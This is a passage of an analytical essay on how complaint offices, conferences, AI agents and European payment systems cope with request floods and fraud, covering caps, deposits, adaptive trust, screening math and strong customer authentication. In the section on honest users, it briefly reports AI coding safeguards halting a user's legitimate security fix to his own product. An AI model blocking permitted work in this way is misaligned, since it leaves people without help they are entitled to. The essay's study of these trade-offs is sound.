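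| Rule | Ordinary complaints decided, one account each | With ten accounts per heavy filer |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among complaints | 30 of 90 | 30 of 90 |
| Cap of three complaints per account | 90 of 90 | 50 of 90 |
| One complaint from every account before anyone's second | 90 of 90 | 75 of 90 |

Choosing complaints by lottery is unfair to people who send only a few, because someone who sends 70 gets 70 chances. It also encourages everyone to send more. Taking turns by account avoids this, and it doesn't turn anyone away in a quiet week. But a resident reporting a gas leak can't safely wait for her turn, so the office would have to pick out urgent cases first, and agents would soon learn to mark every complaint urgent.

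Caps mainly burden people who have an honest reason to file a lot, such as a professor with many students or a volunteer who writes complaints for a whole housing estate. STOC lets authors ask the committee's chair for an exception. Some conferences are much stricter with newcomers. ICLR allows 20 papers per author but only one from someone who has never published at a major conference in the field. CVPR, a computer vision conference, allows 25, but only one of them may have no author with the publication record needed to review for the conference. These rules make a new identity less useful, but they also hold back honest beginners.

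How much extra accounts weaken a cap depends on what people want from filing. A daily limit of 50 posts per account would have cut the Moltbook campaigns from 7,179 posts to 100, but the operator could have made all 7,179 by using 144 accounts. STOC's cap is harder to evade this way because researchers want credit for their papers, and a paper under an invented name earns them none. A resident who wants a street light fixed has no such reason to use their own name. The council could check identities, but that also burdens some people more than others. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, warn authors without an institution that verifying their accounts for that conference may take a couple of weeks.

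### Fees and deposits

Opening extra accounts doesn't reduce a flat fee. At $5 a complaint, 70 complaints cost $350 whether they come from one account or seventy. But a fee also discourages the poorest residents from filing even once, and their street lights may be the ones most in need of repair. The office could make each account's first two complaints free and charge $10 for each one after that. Somebody with one account would then pay $680 for 70 complaints, but somebody with 35 accounts would pay nothing.

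With a refundable deposit of, say, $20, the office returns the money if it finds the complaint reasonable. Someone with a 95% chance of getting it back expects to lose $1, while someone who sends in guesses and has a 20% chance expects to lose $16. The deposit works well against junk but does much less to limit volume, because the heavy filers here send reasonable complaints and would expect to lose only $70 on 70 complaints a week. Residents would also need $20 to spare while they waited.

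The conditions for a refund matter too. If curl took deposits and returned them only for confirmed vulnerabilities, about 85% of reporters would lose their money, including many who had found real bugs. Such a deposit might well have deterred the invented reports of 2025, but by the spring of 2026 it would mostly have punished people who sent useful reports.

### Proof that a person is behind it

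STOC's videos restore some of the effort that AI removed. Extra accounts don't help submitters much, because every paper needs its own talk. But watching all 1,665 videos would take the committee 555 to 830 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of its 99 members, so STOC doesn't require reviewers to watch them. The chance that a reviewer will watch may be enough to deter people who can't explain their own paper.

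At NeurIPS (2026), another machine-learning conference, detection software flagged 273 of 969 position-paper submissions as substantially written by AI. Their authors had to supply a record of how they had worked to show that they had followed the rules. The Decoder reported that a large preprint server now requires proof that a journal or conference has accepted a computer science review article before posting it. This saves the server's moderators a lot of reading because reviewers elsewhere do the first check.

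Requiring proof of understanding suits a conference, where authors will have to give a talk anyway, but it would be a bad rule for a complaints office. A resident who reads poorly or speaks little English may use an agent because she can't explain the procedure, and her complaint about a broken street light is as valid as anyone else's. The office could reasonably ask her to confirm what is wrong and where, since she knows both.

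### Limits inside the agent

An agent's developer can also set limits, such as five complaints per user per week to any one office. This restricts only that company's customers, and they can get around it by using several accounts or agents. If ten companies each allowed five, one person could send 50 a week without breaking any company's rule. The office is better placed to set the limit because only it sees all the complaints.

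But an agent can reduce the work it causes in ways that no office can enforce, with little inconvenience to the user. It can check whether someone has already reported the problem, which would have spared Knuth most of his recent mail. It can put ten broken lights in the same street into one complaint. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) complains that AI reports run to hundreds of lines, and would like the human to start with a short paragraph on the problem.

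The recipient's consent also makes a difference. On November 5, curl received a single automated email from Anthropic reporting 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of them low severity, and 23 ordinary bugs. Even at three hours each, the 45 vulnerabilities would take 135 hours to assess. But curl had signed up for the scans, and Stenberg (2026) points out in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that other people would probably have found and reported the same flaws separately. The email also included ways to reproduce the problems and, in many cases, suggested fixes.

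### The case for loyalty to the user

A user who acts lawfully can fairly ask why her agent should hold back for the sake of strangers. The council invited complaints, and if it wants a cap, it can announce one that she could see, argue against and ask to be exempted from. If her agent quietly drops her weaker complaints, a software company has decided which of her rights she can use, and she can't do any of these things.

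People with money already have someone to file their property tax appeals. *Gender Bias and Property Taxes* (2024) describes professional agents in Texas who represent large numbers of homeowners at tax hearings and know the process far better than homeowners who represent themselves. An AI agent could give similar help to a family that would never hire a professional. AEI's *The AI Revolution in Property Tax Assessment* makes this argument for software that prepares ready-to-file appeals. If AI agents limit their filings and paid professionals don't, the queue gets shorter mainly by excluding people who had only just become able to appeal.

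A flood of valid requests can also be evidence of a real problem at the institution. If thousands of homeowners appeal because the county valued their houses wrongly, the county could fix the valuations. Stenberg, though exhausted, refuses to ignore real vulnerabilities just because AI found them, since that would leave curl's users exposed.

### The case for restraint

The other people in the queue have the same rights as the user, and many of them may be using the same agent. Suppose 100 residents each have one serious complaint, worth 10 points to them if it is decided, and four trivial ones worth 1 point each. The office decides 100 complaints, picked at random, and discards the rest. Each resident gets 10 points if everyone sends only the serious complaint, but an average of 2.8 if everyone sends all five, because each complaint then has a one-in-five chance of being decided.

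Each resident still does better by sending all five, whatever the others do. He gets about 13.5 instead of 10 if the other 99 hold back, and 2.8 instead of about 2.0 if they don't. An agent that is loyal to each user separately will therefore leave all of them worse off. A company whose agent serves the whole town could give every user 10 by sending only serious complaints, so holding back would then be loyal to its users.

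The argument weakens quickly as the company's share falls. If it serves only ten of the 100 residents and everyone else sends everything, its customers get about 2.2 by holding back and 2.8 by joining in, so they would be right to switch to another agent. Restraint by one company then mostly benefits its competitors' customers, unless the office sets a limit that binds everyone.

An agent should probably send whatever its user has a real interest in sending, cut duplicates and padding, and obey any limit the recipient has posted. It should also refuse to open extra accounts to get around that limit. American law already restricts some ways of evading purchase limits on event tickets. If the agent thinks a trivial complaint will only slow down the user's serious one, it can tell her so and let her choose.

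Agents could adopt another limit that applies to lawyers. Rule 4.4(a) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules forbids lawyers to use means with no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden someone else. Under this rule, an agent could help a resident with 40 real grievances but not one who tells it to overwhelm the council with paperwork, even if every form is accurate. Holmes's bad man would hide that purpose from his agent, so the council would have to rely on its cap.

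## How can an agent adjust its trust to the individual user?

A cap on complaints treats a volunteer who writes for a whole housing estate the same as someone who wants to overwhelm the office with paperwork. Under adaptive trust, an agent can treat them differently when it has evidence to tell them apart. Most such systems repeatedly gather signals about a user or request, use them to estimate risk, choose a response, and revise the estimate after seeing what happens.

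ChatGPT uses a loop like this to find users under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, a model uses the account's age, the times of day when someone uses it, usage patterns and the user's stated age to estimate whether the account probably belongs to a minor. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teenage version by default, according to its explanation in *About our SID activities* on the EU website Better Internet for Kids. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warns that an account with adult access may later move to the teenage version. The user then gets an email and can prove their age to move back. Some adults have had to prove their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that new accounts, late-night use and questions about topics that interest teenagers may all put an adult in the teenage version, even a long-standing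 subscriber.

### From signals to a response

A refund agent could estimate risk with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of abuse by how much more common a signal is among abusers than among honest users:

odds after the signal = odds before × P(signal | abusive) / P(signal | honest).

Suppose 1% of kettle claims are false, so the odds that a claim is false are 1 to 99. The agent finds that the customer's photo has appeared in an earlier claim. If that happens with 20% of false claims and 0.1% of honest ones, it multiplies the odds by 200, raising the chance that this claim is false to about two-thirds. A designer can multiply in more signals the same way, but only if they are independent. A new account almost always has a short purchase history, so counting both would exaggerate the risk.

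If the chance that a claim is false is 1%, the agent should just file it. As the risk rises, the agent can hold the claim for a day while the shop compares photos, ask the customer to confirm what broke, require a receipt, pass the claim to a person or refuse it. The choice depends on the possible harm as well as that chance. A 5% chance that a kettle claim is false justifies a question at most, while a 5% chance that someone is planning an attack with a virus is far above the point where the expected harm of helping equals the benefit.

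The agent then updates the score with the result of the check. A receipt that matches the shop's records should bring the score back down. Without that correction, a customer whose husband had already submitted the same photo would face extra checks for years.

### Signals a user can invent

Anyone can type that they are a nurse. Suppose a chatbot gives fuller answers about drug doses to people who say so. Real nurses may be more likely than abusers to mention it at first, but once abusers learn that it works, they will all say it, and the claim will no longer distinguish the two groups. A stated job can still help the agent write its answer at the right level, as long as it doesn't give the user access to anything risky.

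Signals from someone other than the user are harder to invent, such as a courier's record that a parcel never arrived. Others take time or money to build up, such as a two-year-old account with ordinary purchases, although a fraudster can buy one. Users can't hide some signals without defeating their own purpose. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of a spammer who could make a message look innocent by removing its link to malicious software, but the message would then no longer do its job. Similarly, the man with three hundred refund claims could look like an ordinary customer by filing only one, but he would then earn only about as much as one claim pays.

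### Most flags are wrong

Even a good screen for abusive users makes many mistakes when abuse is rare. If a service has a million users and one in a thousand is abusive, a screen that catches 95% of abusers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users will flag 950 abusers and 9,990 honest users.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive users | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest users | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

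Only 950 of the 10,940 flags (8.7%) are correct. If one user in 100,000 were abusive, about one in every thousand flags from the same screen would be correct. The Cato Institute makes this point about screening for terrorists, and warns that many tests for rare conditions may do more harm than good.

A screen can still be very useful when most of its flags are wrong. In this example, a flagged user is 87 times as likely to be abusive as the average user. Whether the service should refuse flagged users depends on how much harm each abuser does with its help. The next table shows the total result for three levels of harm, where serving an honest user is worth 1.

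| Harm per abuser | Help everyone | Refuse flagged users | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +994,000 | +988,760 | 0 |
| 999 | 0 | +939,060 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | −999 million | −49 million | 0 |

At a harm of 999, screening turns a service that was worth nothing into a very good one. Refusing flagged users is the best of the three policies when the harm is between about 10.5 and 19,780. Below that range, turning away 9,990 honest users loses more value than stopping 950 abusers saves. Above it, the 50 abusers whom the screen misses do more harm than the honest users gain in total.

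With a harm of a million, refusing everyone remains the best policy until the screen catches about 99.9% of abusers, assuming it still flags only 1% of honest users. A company could catch more abusers by accepting more false positives. A screen that caught 99.95% of abusers and flagged 30% of honest users would come out about 199,000 ahead. But the company would have trouble proving that its screen was that accurate. To be 95% confident that the screen misses fewer than one abuser in a thousand, the company would have to test it on about 3,000 known abusers without a miss, and those abusers would have to resemble future ones.

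Instead of refusing flagged users, the service can use a step-up check, such as asking for a receipt. Suppose all honest users have a receipt, but having to find it reduces the value of the help by a tenth, and 10% of the abusers manage to forge one. If each abuser does 20 units of harm, the check beats refusal by about 7,100 units. If each does 999 units, the check is worse by about 86,000, because 95 abusers get through. It would then be worthwhile only if fewer than about 1% of the flagged abusers could pass it. A step-up check therefore suits moderate harms, while severe ones need a check that is very hard to cheat.

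These calculations assume that enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh the harm of a false flag, which not everyone accepts. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, a paper on forensic evidence, finds that the threshold with the best overall results depends on the relative numbers of guilty and innocent people. But it also cites the legal scholar E.K. Cheng, who argues that courts must keep the risk of convicting an innocent person acceptably low, even if a higher risk would give better overall results. A refused refund is much less serious than a conviction, so Cheng's argument has more force when a flag can lead to a permanent ban or a call to the police.

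### Whom to check when checks are scarce

If a company can review only a few accounts by hand, checking people in proportion to how suspicious they look can be no better than picking them at random. The computer scientist William Press showed this for ethnic profiling at airports in his 2009 paper *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*.

Press imagined one offender hidden among *N* people. Person *i* is the offender with probability *p*ᵢ, and each check falls on person *i* with probability *q*ᵢ. The inspectors keep no record of whom they have checked. If person *i* is the offender, finding them takes 1/*q*ᵢ checks on average, so the overall average is

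*p*₁/*q*₁ + *p*₂/*q*₂ + … + *p*ₙ/*q*ₙ.

Under random checks, every *q*ᵢ is 1/*N* and the sum is *N*. If checks are proportional to suspicion, every *q*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ, so each term is 1 and the sum is again *N*. The average is lowest when *q*ᵢ is proportional to the square root of *p*ᵢ. According to Scientific American's *Face Value*, someone nine times as likely to be the offender should get three times as many checks.

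For example, suppose a company knows that one of its 1,000 accounts belongs to a fraudster. One hundred accounts look suspicious, and each of them is nine times as likely to be the fraudster's as each of the other 900. There is then an even chance that the fraudster's account is one of the suspicious 100.

| How the company picks accounts | Average checks if he is in the suspicious group | Average checks if he isn't | Overall average |
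|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to suspicion | 200 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| By the square root of suspicion | 400 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Once each, most suspicious first | about 50 | about 550 | about 300 |

Checking customers in proportion to suspicion finds the fraudster quickly if he looks suspicious. If he doesn't, the company keeps rechecking the same 100 innocent customers. The last row matters most for a company that keeps records, because it can cross off the accounts it has cleared and needs fewer than half as many checks as with the square-root rule. It can't cross them off forever, because a cleared customer may later commit fraud or sell the account.

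*Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) lists several other assumptions behind the result: there is exactly one offender, the suspicion scores are accurate and don't change, and a check never accuses an innocent person. If a check sometimes misses the offender, the best rule also gives extra checks to people who are harder to catch. The paper also reports an objection by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng that inspectors who can make only a fixed number of checks should minimise the chance that the offender escapes, instead of the average number of checks needed to find him.

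The rule also works poorly for a harm that happens once. Skeptic's Play's *The mathematics of profiling* (2012) points out that a hijacker passes through security with a weapon only once, so inspectors don't waste effort by rechecking the same innocent trip. They should treat each ticket as a separate case and search the riskiest. Evidence from police searches supports this. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* examines officers who frisked more than 40% of even the lowest-risk people they stopped. Had they frisked only high-risk people, they could have searched far fewer people and found almost as many weapons. An agent asked for help with a virus is in the same position and should check the riskiest requests, whoever sent them.

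Hoogstrate and Klaassen add that the chance of a check on each visit should depend on how often the customer visits. If a daily customer and a weekly one are equally suspicious, the daily customer should have a seventh of the chance of a check on each visit. At a flat rate per visit, she would be checked seven times as often despite being no more suspicious. This doesn't help the man with three hundred claims, because the frequency of his claims is itself a reason for suspicion.

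### Why some checks should be random

People can learn how a screen works even if the company tries to keep its scoring secret. Hardt and colleagues note that details leak and that outsiders can often work out the rules from the decisions. This is easy with an agent, since a user can send slightly different requests and see which ones go through.

*How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) examines how terrorists could do this at an airport. A group sends its members on ordinary flights to see which of them get a thorough search. On the day of the attack, it sends someone who didn't get one, so that person will be thoroughly searched only if picked at random. If the basic search has a 20% chance of finding the weapon and the thorough one 85%, the attacker gets through 80% of the time when there are no random searches. If one low-risk passenger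 in five is picked at random for the thorough search, the figure falls to 67%.

A refund fraudster can test a screen the same way with extra accounts. If each account has a 95% chance of being flagged, and the flags are independent, someone with 20 accounts has a 64% chance that at least one escapes. With 60 accounts, that chance rises to 95%. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that flags are independent for terrorists, because investigators may know that group members are connected. A company can likewise look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card.

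They also show that testing the system can put an attacker off. In their example, a lone terrorist has a 60% chance of being on the high-risk list and won't attack unless he expects at least a 25% chance of success. His overall chance of success is 41% if he attacks without testing, but 32% if he tests first, because he gives up whenever he gets the extra search. However, someone making false refund claims has no reason to give up unless a failed claim costs him something, such as a deposit or an account he paid for.

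Random checks work particularly well against repeated abuse. Suppose the refund agent asks for a receipt on 2% of claims, whatever their score. A customer with one broken kettle will probably never be asked for one. A man who files 300 claims will be asked after 50 claims on average, and has only about a 0.2% chance of never being asked. The same 2% rate does almost nothing to stop someone who needs a dangerous answer only once.

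Random checks also show a company what its screen misses. If staff review only flagged claims, they find only the kinds of fraud that the screen already recognises, and the next version will miss the same kinds as the current one. Learning from random checks is slow when abuse is rare, though. In the million-user example, reviewers would have to check about 20,000 unflagged users to find one abuser.

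Better checks for everyone may do more good than better profiling. In Martonosi and Barnett's model, the chance of stopping an attacker is roughly the basic search's chance of success, plus the chance of a flag multiplied by how much the thorough search adds. Their guesses of 20%, 50% and 30% give a total of 35%. Raising the basic search's figure by five percentage points, while the thorough search still adds 30 points, raises the total by five points, but improving the flagging by five points raises it by only 1.5. They admit that the estimates are rough, but the reason for the difference is general. A better basic search also catches the people whom the screen wrongly trusts. For an agent, the equivalent of the basic search is a rule applied to every user, such as never inventing a defect.

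### Honest users have to prove themselves too

Hardt and colleagues describe screening as a game in which a Jury publishes a rule for accepting people and a Contestant, having seen the rule, can make some effort to change how he appears before the Jury decides. In their example, a school admits children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well, and parents respond by filling their attics with unread books. The Jury does best if it allows for this in advance, usually by raising the threshold for acceptance. On spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, a classifier designed this way beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the researchers' estimates of the effort it took were partly wrong.

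Finding the best rule can be very hard. Hardt and colleagues give a fast method for cases like the books, where the cost of faking depends simply on how far someone has to move. They prove that for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar hardness result for the less ambitious goal of finding a rule that no small change would improve.

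A higher bar also affects honest people. Suppose the refund service lets customers skip the receipt check if they have made enough purchases. Honest customers have made three to twelve purchases and fraudsters zero to two, with each group spread evenly across its range. A purchase made only to raise the count costs $5, and skipping the check is worth $29 to anyone.

| Purchases required | Fraudsters kept out | Average cost for honest customers to qualify |
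|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | $0 |
| 6 | One-third | $3.00 |
| 7 | Two-thirds | $5.00 |
| 8 | All | $7.50 |

Requiring three purchases would separate the groups perfectly if nobody changed their behavior in response. Since fraudsters will pay for up to five extra purchases, the service has to require eight to keep them all out. The last column shows the *social burden*, which *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines as the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to pay to get it. The paper proves that, for a broad class of costs, an institution can't become more accurate than it would be with a bar set as if nobody would game it, unless it also raises this burden.

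Signals that agents can fake cheaply are bad for honest users as well as for the company. If an AI agent could place the unnecessary purchases for $2 each, the service would have to require 17 of them, and the average cost to honest customers would rise from $7.50 to $19.

Some groups also find it harder to qualify. If an unnecessary purchase costs one group twice as much as another, the gap in their average burden grows from $3 when the service requires six purchases to $7.50 when it requires eight. Milli and colleagues prove that when one group faces higher costs in this way, raising the bar can't shrink the gap. They find a related problem in 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher bar would demand more extra effort from the Black borrowers. The researchers had to assume how much effort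 it takes to raise a score, so the data support the direction of the effect better than its size. They also note that careless applicants make grammatical mistakes, but so do careful people writing in a second language. A refund agent that treated clumsy writing as a sign of fraud would therefore keep asking honest immigrants for proof.

Milli and colleagues recommend setting the bar between the one that ignores gaming and the one that is most accurate. They also suggest dropping any requirement that burdens people heavily and adds little accuracy, and raising the bar gradually as people learn to game it. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a training method that lets a designer control the trade-off directly. In the refund example, the right requirement depends on how much each fraudster takes. If the shops lose only a few dollars to each one, three purchases may be enough.

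Honest users can strongly resent this burden, especially when they have the most to lose from abuse. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. It found one, but the safeguards stopped it while it was fixing the problem. To get an exemption from the safeguards, the engineer would have had to submit an identity document, wait several business days and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. The engineer could prove control of the product, and a check within the tool that accepted such proof might have taken minutes instead of days.

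### Who should hold the user's history?

Adaptive trust works better with a record of what a user has done. Either the model or the platform around it could use that record, but the platform is usually the better choice because it can compare accounts, restrict which employees see the data, and let users challenge mistakes.

A model that reads a user's whole history might also let an unrelated past request affect how it judges a new one. Someone who once asked which household chemicals give off dangerous gas could get a suspicious reply to a question about a broken kettle. Anyone who borrowed the account might persuade the model to reveal the history. And since the user wrote much of that history, an abuser could easily fill it with a few weeks of harmless questions to appear trustworthy.

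The platform could instead keep the history to itself and give the model a narrow instruction, such as to ask for a receipt before filing, without telling it why. The model could still report what it notices in the conversation, such as a customer changing his story. But it couldn't explain the decision to the customer, so the company has to let the customer appeal to someone who can.

Records and human review can lead a company to report a user to the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic did this. In the first, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Anthropic banned his account and informed the police. He later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by the time it published the story. Few people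 would want a company to ignore such a message, but Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for these referrals, so users can't know what would lead to one.

People who never come close to a threshold lose some privacy too. To estimate who is under 18, OpenAI looks at the times of day when users are active, including adults. If the service in the million-user example asked everyone it flagged for an identity document, it would ask more than ten honest people for every abuser. Collecting less data reduces the damage from a leak or a wrong guess, though it also makes some abuse harder to find. The refund service can catch most repeat fraud without storing what customers said to the agent. It needs only a count of recent claims and a digital fingerprint of each photo, which lets it recognise a copy without keeping the picture.

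## What has payment-fraud prevention learned about matching checks to risk?

Banks have used step-up checks for years, and in Europe they have to report how much fraud gets past them. In a typical card fraud, a thief uses stolen card details to buy things online. In transfer fraud, a fraudster either breaks into the victim's bank account and sends money to an account he controls, or persuades the victim to send it. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), found that fraudulent card payments averaged €76 in 2024 and fraudulent transfers averaged €2,155.

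### A check that depends on the fraud rate

European law requires *strong customer authentication* for most electronic payments. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), customers have to supply at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, this produces a code that works once, for one amount and one payee. Changing either invalidates the code. A failed attempt must not reveal which proof was wrong, and the bank has to block access after at most five failures in a row.

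Because these checks take effort, the regulation has exemptions. A bank can skip the check on an online payment of up to €30 if, since the last check, the customer has spent no more than €100 this way or made no more than five such payments. For larger amounts, a payment provider can use *transaction risk analysis*, a form of adaptive trust. The provider scores each payment on signals such as the customer's spending pattern, device and location. It may skip the check only if nothing looks wrong and its own recent fraud rate is within a fixed limit.

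The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the limits. The table also gives the average fraud on the largest permitted payment if fraud were exactly at the limit.

| Largest payment | Limit for online card payments | Average fraud per payment | Limit for online transfers | Average fraud per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents | 0.015% | 1.5 cents |
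| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents | 0.01% | 2.5 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents | 0.005% | 2.5 cents |

A provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of fraudulent online payments over 90 days by the value of all online payments of the same type, including those that went through the full check. Stolen money counts even if the provider recovers it. If the rate exceeds the limit for a given payment size, the provider has to tell its regulator immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters over the limit, it loses the exemption from the full check for payments of that size until its rate has been back within the limit for a quarter. Auditors check the figures every year.

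A provider that skips the check also becomes liable if the payment was unauthorised. The customer's bank and the shop's payment provider are usually different companies, and the EBA has confirmed that only the one that wants to skip the check needs a low fraud rate.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a woman uses her card to buy a €180 coffee machine online. The shop's payment provider has a fraud rate of 0.05%, so it can consider skipping the check on payments of up to €250. She is at home, using a phone she has used before, and the amount is normal for her. The provider skips the check, her bank agrees, and the payment goes through with one tap.

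If the machine cost €280, the provider could skip the approval step only with a fraud rate of 0.01% or less. Its rate is higher, so her banking app would show her the shop's name and the amount, and she would approve the payment with her fingerprint. She would also have to do this for the €180 machine if the order came from a new phone in another country.

Suppose the provider's fraud rate rises to 0.07%. If it stays there for two quarters, all card payments between €100 and €250 will need the check, including hers. Payments of up to €100 can still go through without it, because 0.07% is below the limit for that size. The woman has done nothing wrong, but she has to complete the check because the provider failed to stop enough fraud by other people. If she shops elsewhere out of annoyance, the provider has a commercial reason to improve its screening.

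Many providers probably don't qualify for the higher limits. Online card payments in Europe had an average fraud rate of 0.091% in 2024, and a provider with that rate would qualify only for the €100 limit. However, the average includes some payments that the legal calculation leaves out.

### Do authenticated payments have less fraud?

Payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% from 2023. This was about €2 in every €100,000 paid. For card payments within the area, the EBA and ECB found that the fraud rate was about twice as high without strong authentication as with it, by both value and number of payments. For card payments going outside the area, the rate without strong authentication was three times as high by value and four times as high by number. Among transfers, the fraud rate was higher for authenticated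 payments.

The EBA (2025) concludes that the requirement has helped to reduce fraud. That is probably right for cards, but these comparisons can't show how much it helped, because payments weren't chosen at random for authentication. The transfers that skip the check include those between a customer's own accounts, which thieves have little interest in, and those that companies send through their own secure systems, which thieves have difficulty reaching. Both would have low fraud rates with or without a check.

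Card payments without authentication are just as mixed. These were the fraud rates for some of the main online groups in the second half of 2024:

| Why the provider didn't authenticate the payment | Fraud by value |
|---|---|
| Customer had put the payee on a trusted list | 0.02% |
| Risk analysis | 0.08% |
| Low value | 0.11% |
| Merchant took the payment under an earlier agreement | 0.12% |
| Other reasons | 0.16% |

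Contactless payments in shops, which make up most card payments without authentication, had almost no fraud, so the overall comparison depends partly on how common they are.

The international figures have a similar problem. Card payments to recipients outside the EEA had 17 times the fraud rate of domestic ones, and foreign shops often don't ask for strong authentication. But even among strongly authenticated payments, fraud was much higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, so missing authentication can't explain the whole gap.

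To measure more cleanly how much fraud authentication prevents, a provider could authenticate a small random share of the payments that qualify for an exemption and compare their fraud rate with that of the rest.

### When the customer approves the fraud

Strong authentication is meant to confirm that the real customer approved a payment. Fraudsters can get around it by persuading customers to approve the payment themselves, which in Britain is called *authorised push payment fraud*. A caller might pretend to be from the victim's bank, say that her savings are in danger and tell her to move them to a "safe" account. She approves the transfer with her password and fingerprint, and the money goes to the caller.

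This kind of manipulation accounted for 57% of the value of fraudulent transfers in the first half of 2022 and 76% in the second half of 2024. Annual figures from the EBA and ECB imply that losses from it grew by about 40% between 2023 and 2024, to roughly €1.85 billion, while other transfer fraud fell by about 8%. This is consistent with fraudsters moving to a method the check doesn't stop, although online scams might have grown anyway.

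Customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud in 2024, but only 38% of those from card fraud. One likely reason is that many banks treat any payment that passed strong authentication as authorised by the customer and refuse to refund it. Practice varies widely by country, with Austrian banks bearing about 40% of transfer losses and banks in several other countries bearing almost none.

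Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. Banks can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who took part in the fraud or were grossly negligent. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Previously, the receiving bank had little financial reason to notice that it had opened an account for a fraudster.

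The rule has clearly moved losses from customers to banks. The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced it, reported that victims got back 86% of the money covered by the rule in its first three months. In 2023, under a mostly voluntary system, they had got back about two-thirds of what they lost. It is less clear whether the rule has reduced fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, put total losses at £460 million in 2023 and £451 million in 2024, but they rose by 12% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Losses might have risen more without the rule, but this is hard to test because no comparable group of British banks was exempt from it.

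The EU is about to adopt a narrower version. The Council, which represents the member governments, approved a new Payment Services Regulation by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December (Executive Digest, *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso por burlas e levantamento de dinheiro*, 2026), and the full Parliament is scheduled to hold its final vote on 14 December. Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so probably not before late 2028.

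The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) explains that banks will have to refund consumers tricked by someone posing as their own bank, unless the bank has good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence. The victim must notify the bank promptly and report the crime to the police. The rule doesn't cover someone who pays a fake relative, police officer or investment adviser. The regulation also tightens requirements for monitoring transactions and, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, links failure to monitor them to refunds.

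Another provision deals with manipulation more directly. Customers will be able to limit how much they can pay at once or over a period. If they raise the limit online or by phone, the increase will normally take effect after four hours. A fraudster who talks a customer into raising her limit will have to keep her convinced for that time, during which she may call her bank or a relative. Customers can shorten the delay or turn it off, but that change is also delayed.

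### The customer who lies

The closest match to an exploitative principal is a genuine customer who lies about his own purchase, which is called *first-party fraud*. He might order a kettle, receive it, and tell his bank that it never arrived or that someone else used his card. Strong authentication helps with the claim about his card, because it gives the bank evidence that he approved the payment. It does nothing about the claim that the kettle never arrived, because he did buy it and has the right password, phone and fingerprint.

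Reimbursement rules create new opportunities for this kind of fraud. Suppose a man in Britain sends £10,000 to a friend and then says a stranger tricked him into it. If the banks believe him and deduct £100, he gets £9,900 back, the friend still has the £10,000, and together they have nearly doubled their money. The banks don't have to refund him if they can show he took part in the fraud, but a well-prepared liar will look much like a victim.

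A recent European judgment balances this risk against the needs of honest customers. A Polish woman selling something online followed a link from a supposed buyer and entered her bank login on a fake site. The thief took about €700, and her bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. In *Payment services* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union announced its ruling that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can then try to recover the money from the customer, but it has to prove its case. It can withhold the immediate refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud, and it must report that suspicion to the authorities.

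Paying first and investigating later suits honest customers, who may need the money for rent. It costs banks relatively little as long as they can find the dishonest customers again, and banks have their customers' home addresses. A refund agent that asks customers only for an email address would have much more trouble recovering money from someone who had filed three hundred false claims.

Nobody seems to know how common first-party fraud is. A successful lie goes into the records as a genuine complaint, and many published estimates come from companies that sell fraud prevention. European statistics help little, because the types of fraud that the EBA and ECB count mostly involve a criminal who steals from or deceives the payer, with no obvious category for a payer who lies. Under the main European direct-debit scheme, customers can get a payment refunded within eight weeks without giving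 a reason, and banks needn't find out whether fraud was involved. Thirteen countries reported no direct-debit fraud in 2024, which is probably due more to how fraud is counted than to how customers behave.

### Why the best level of fraud is above zero

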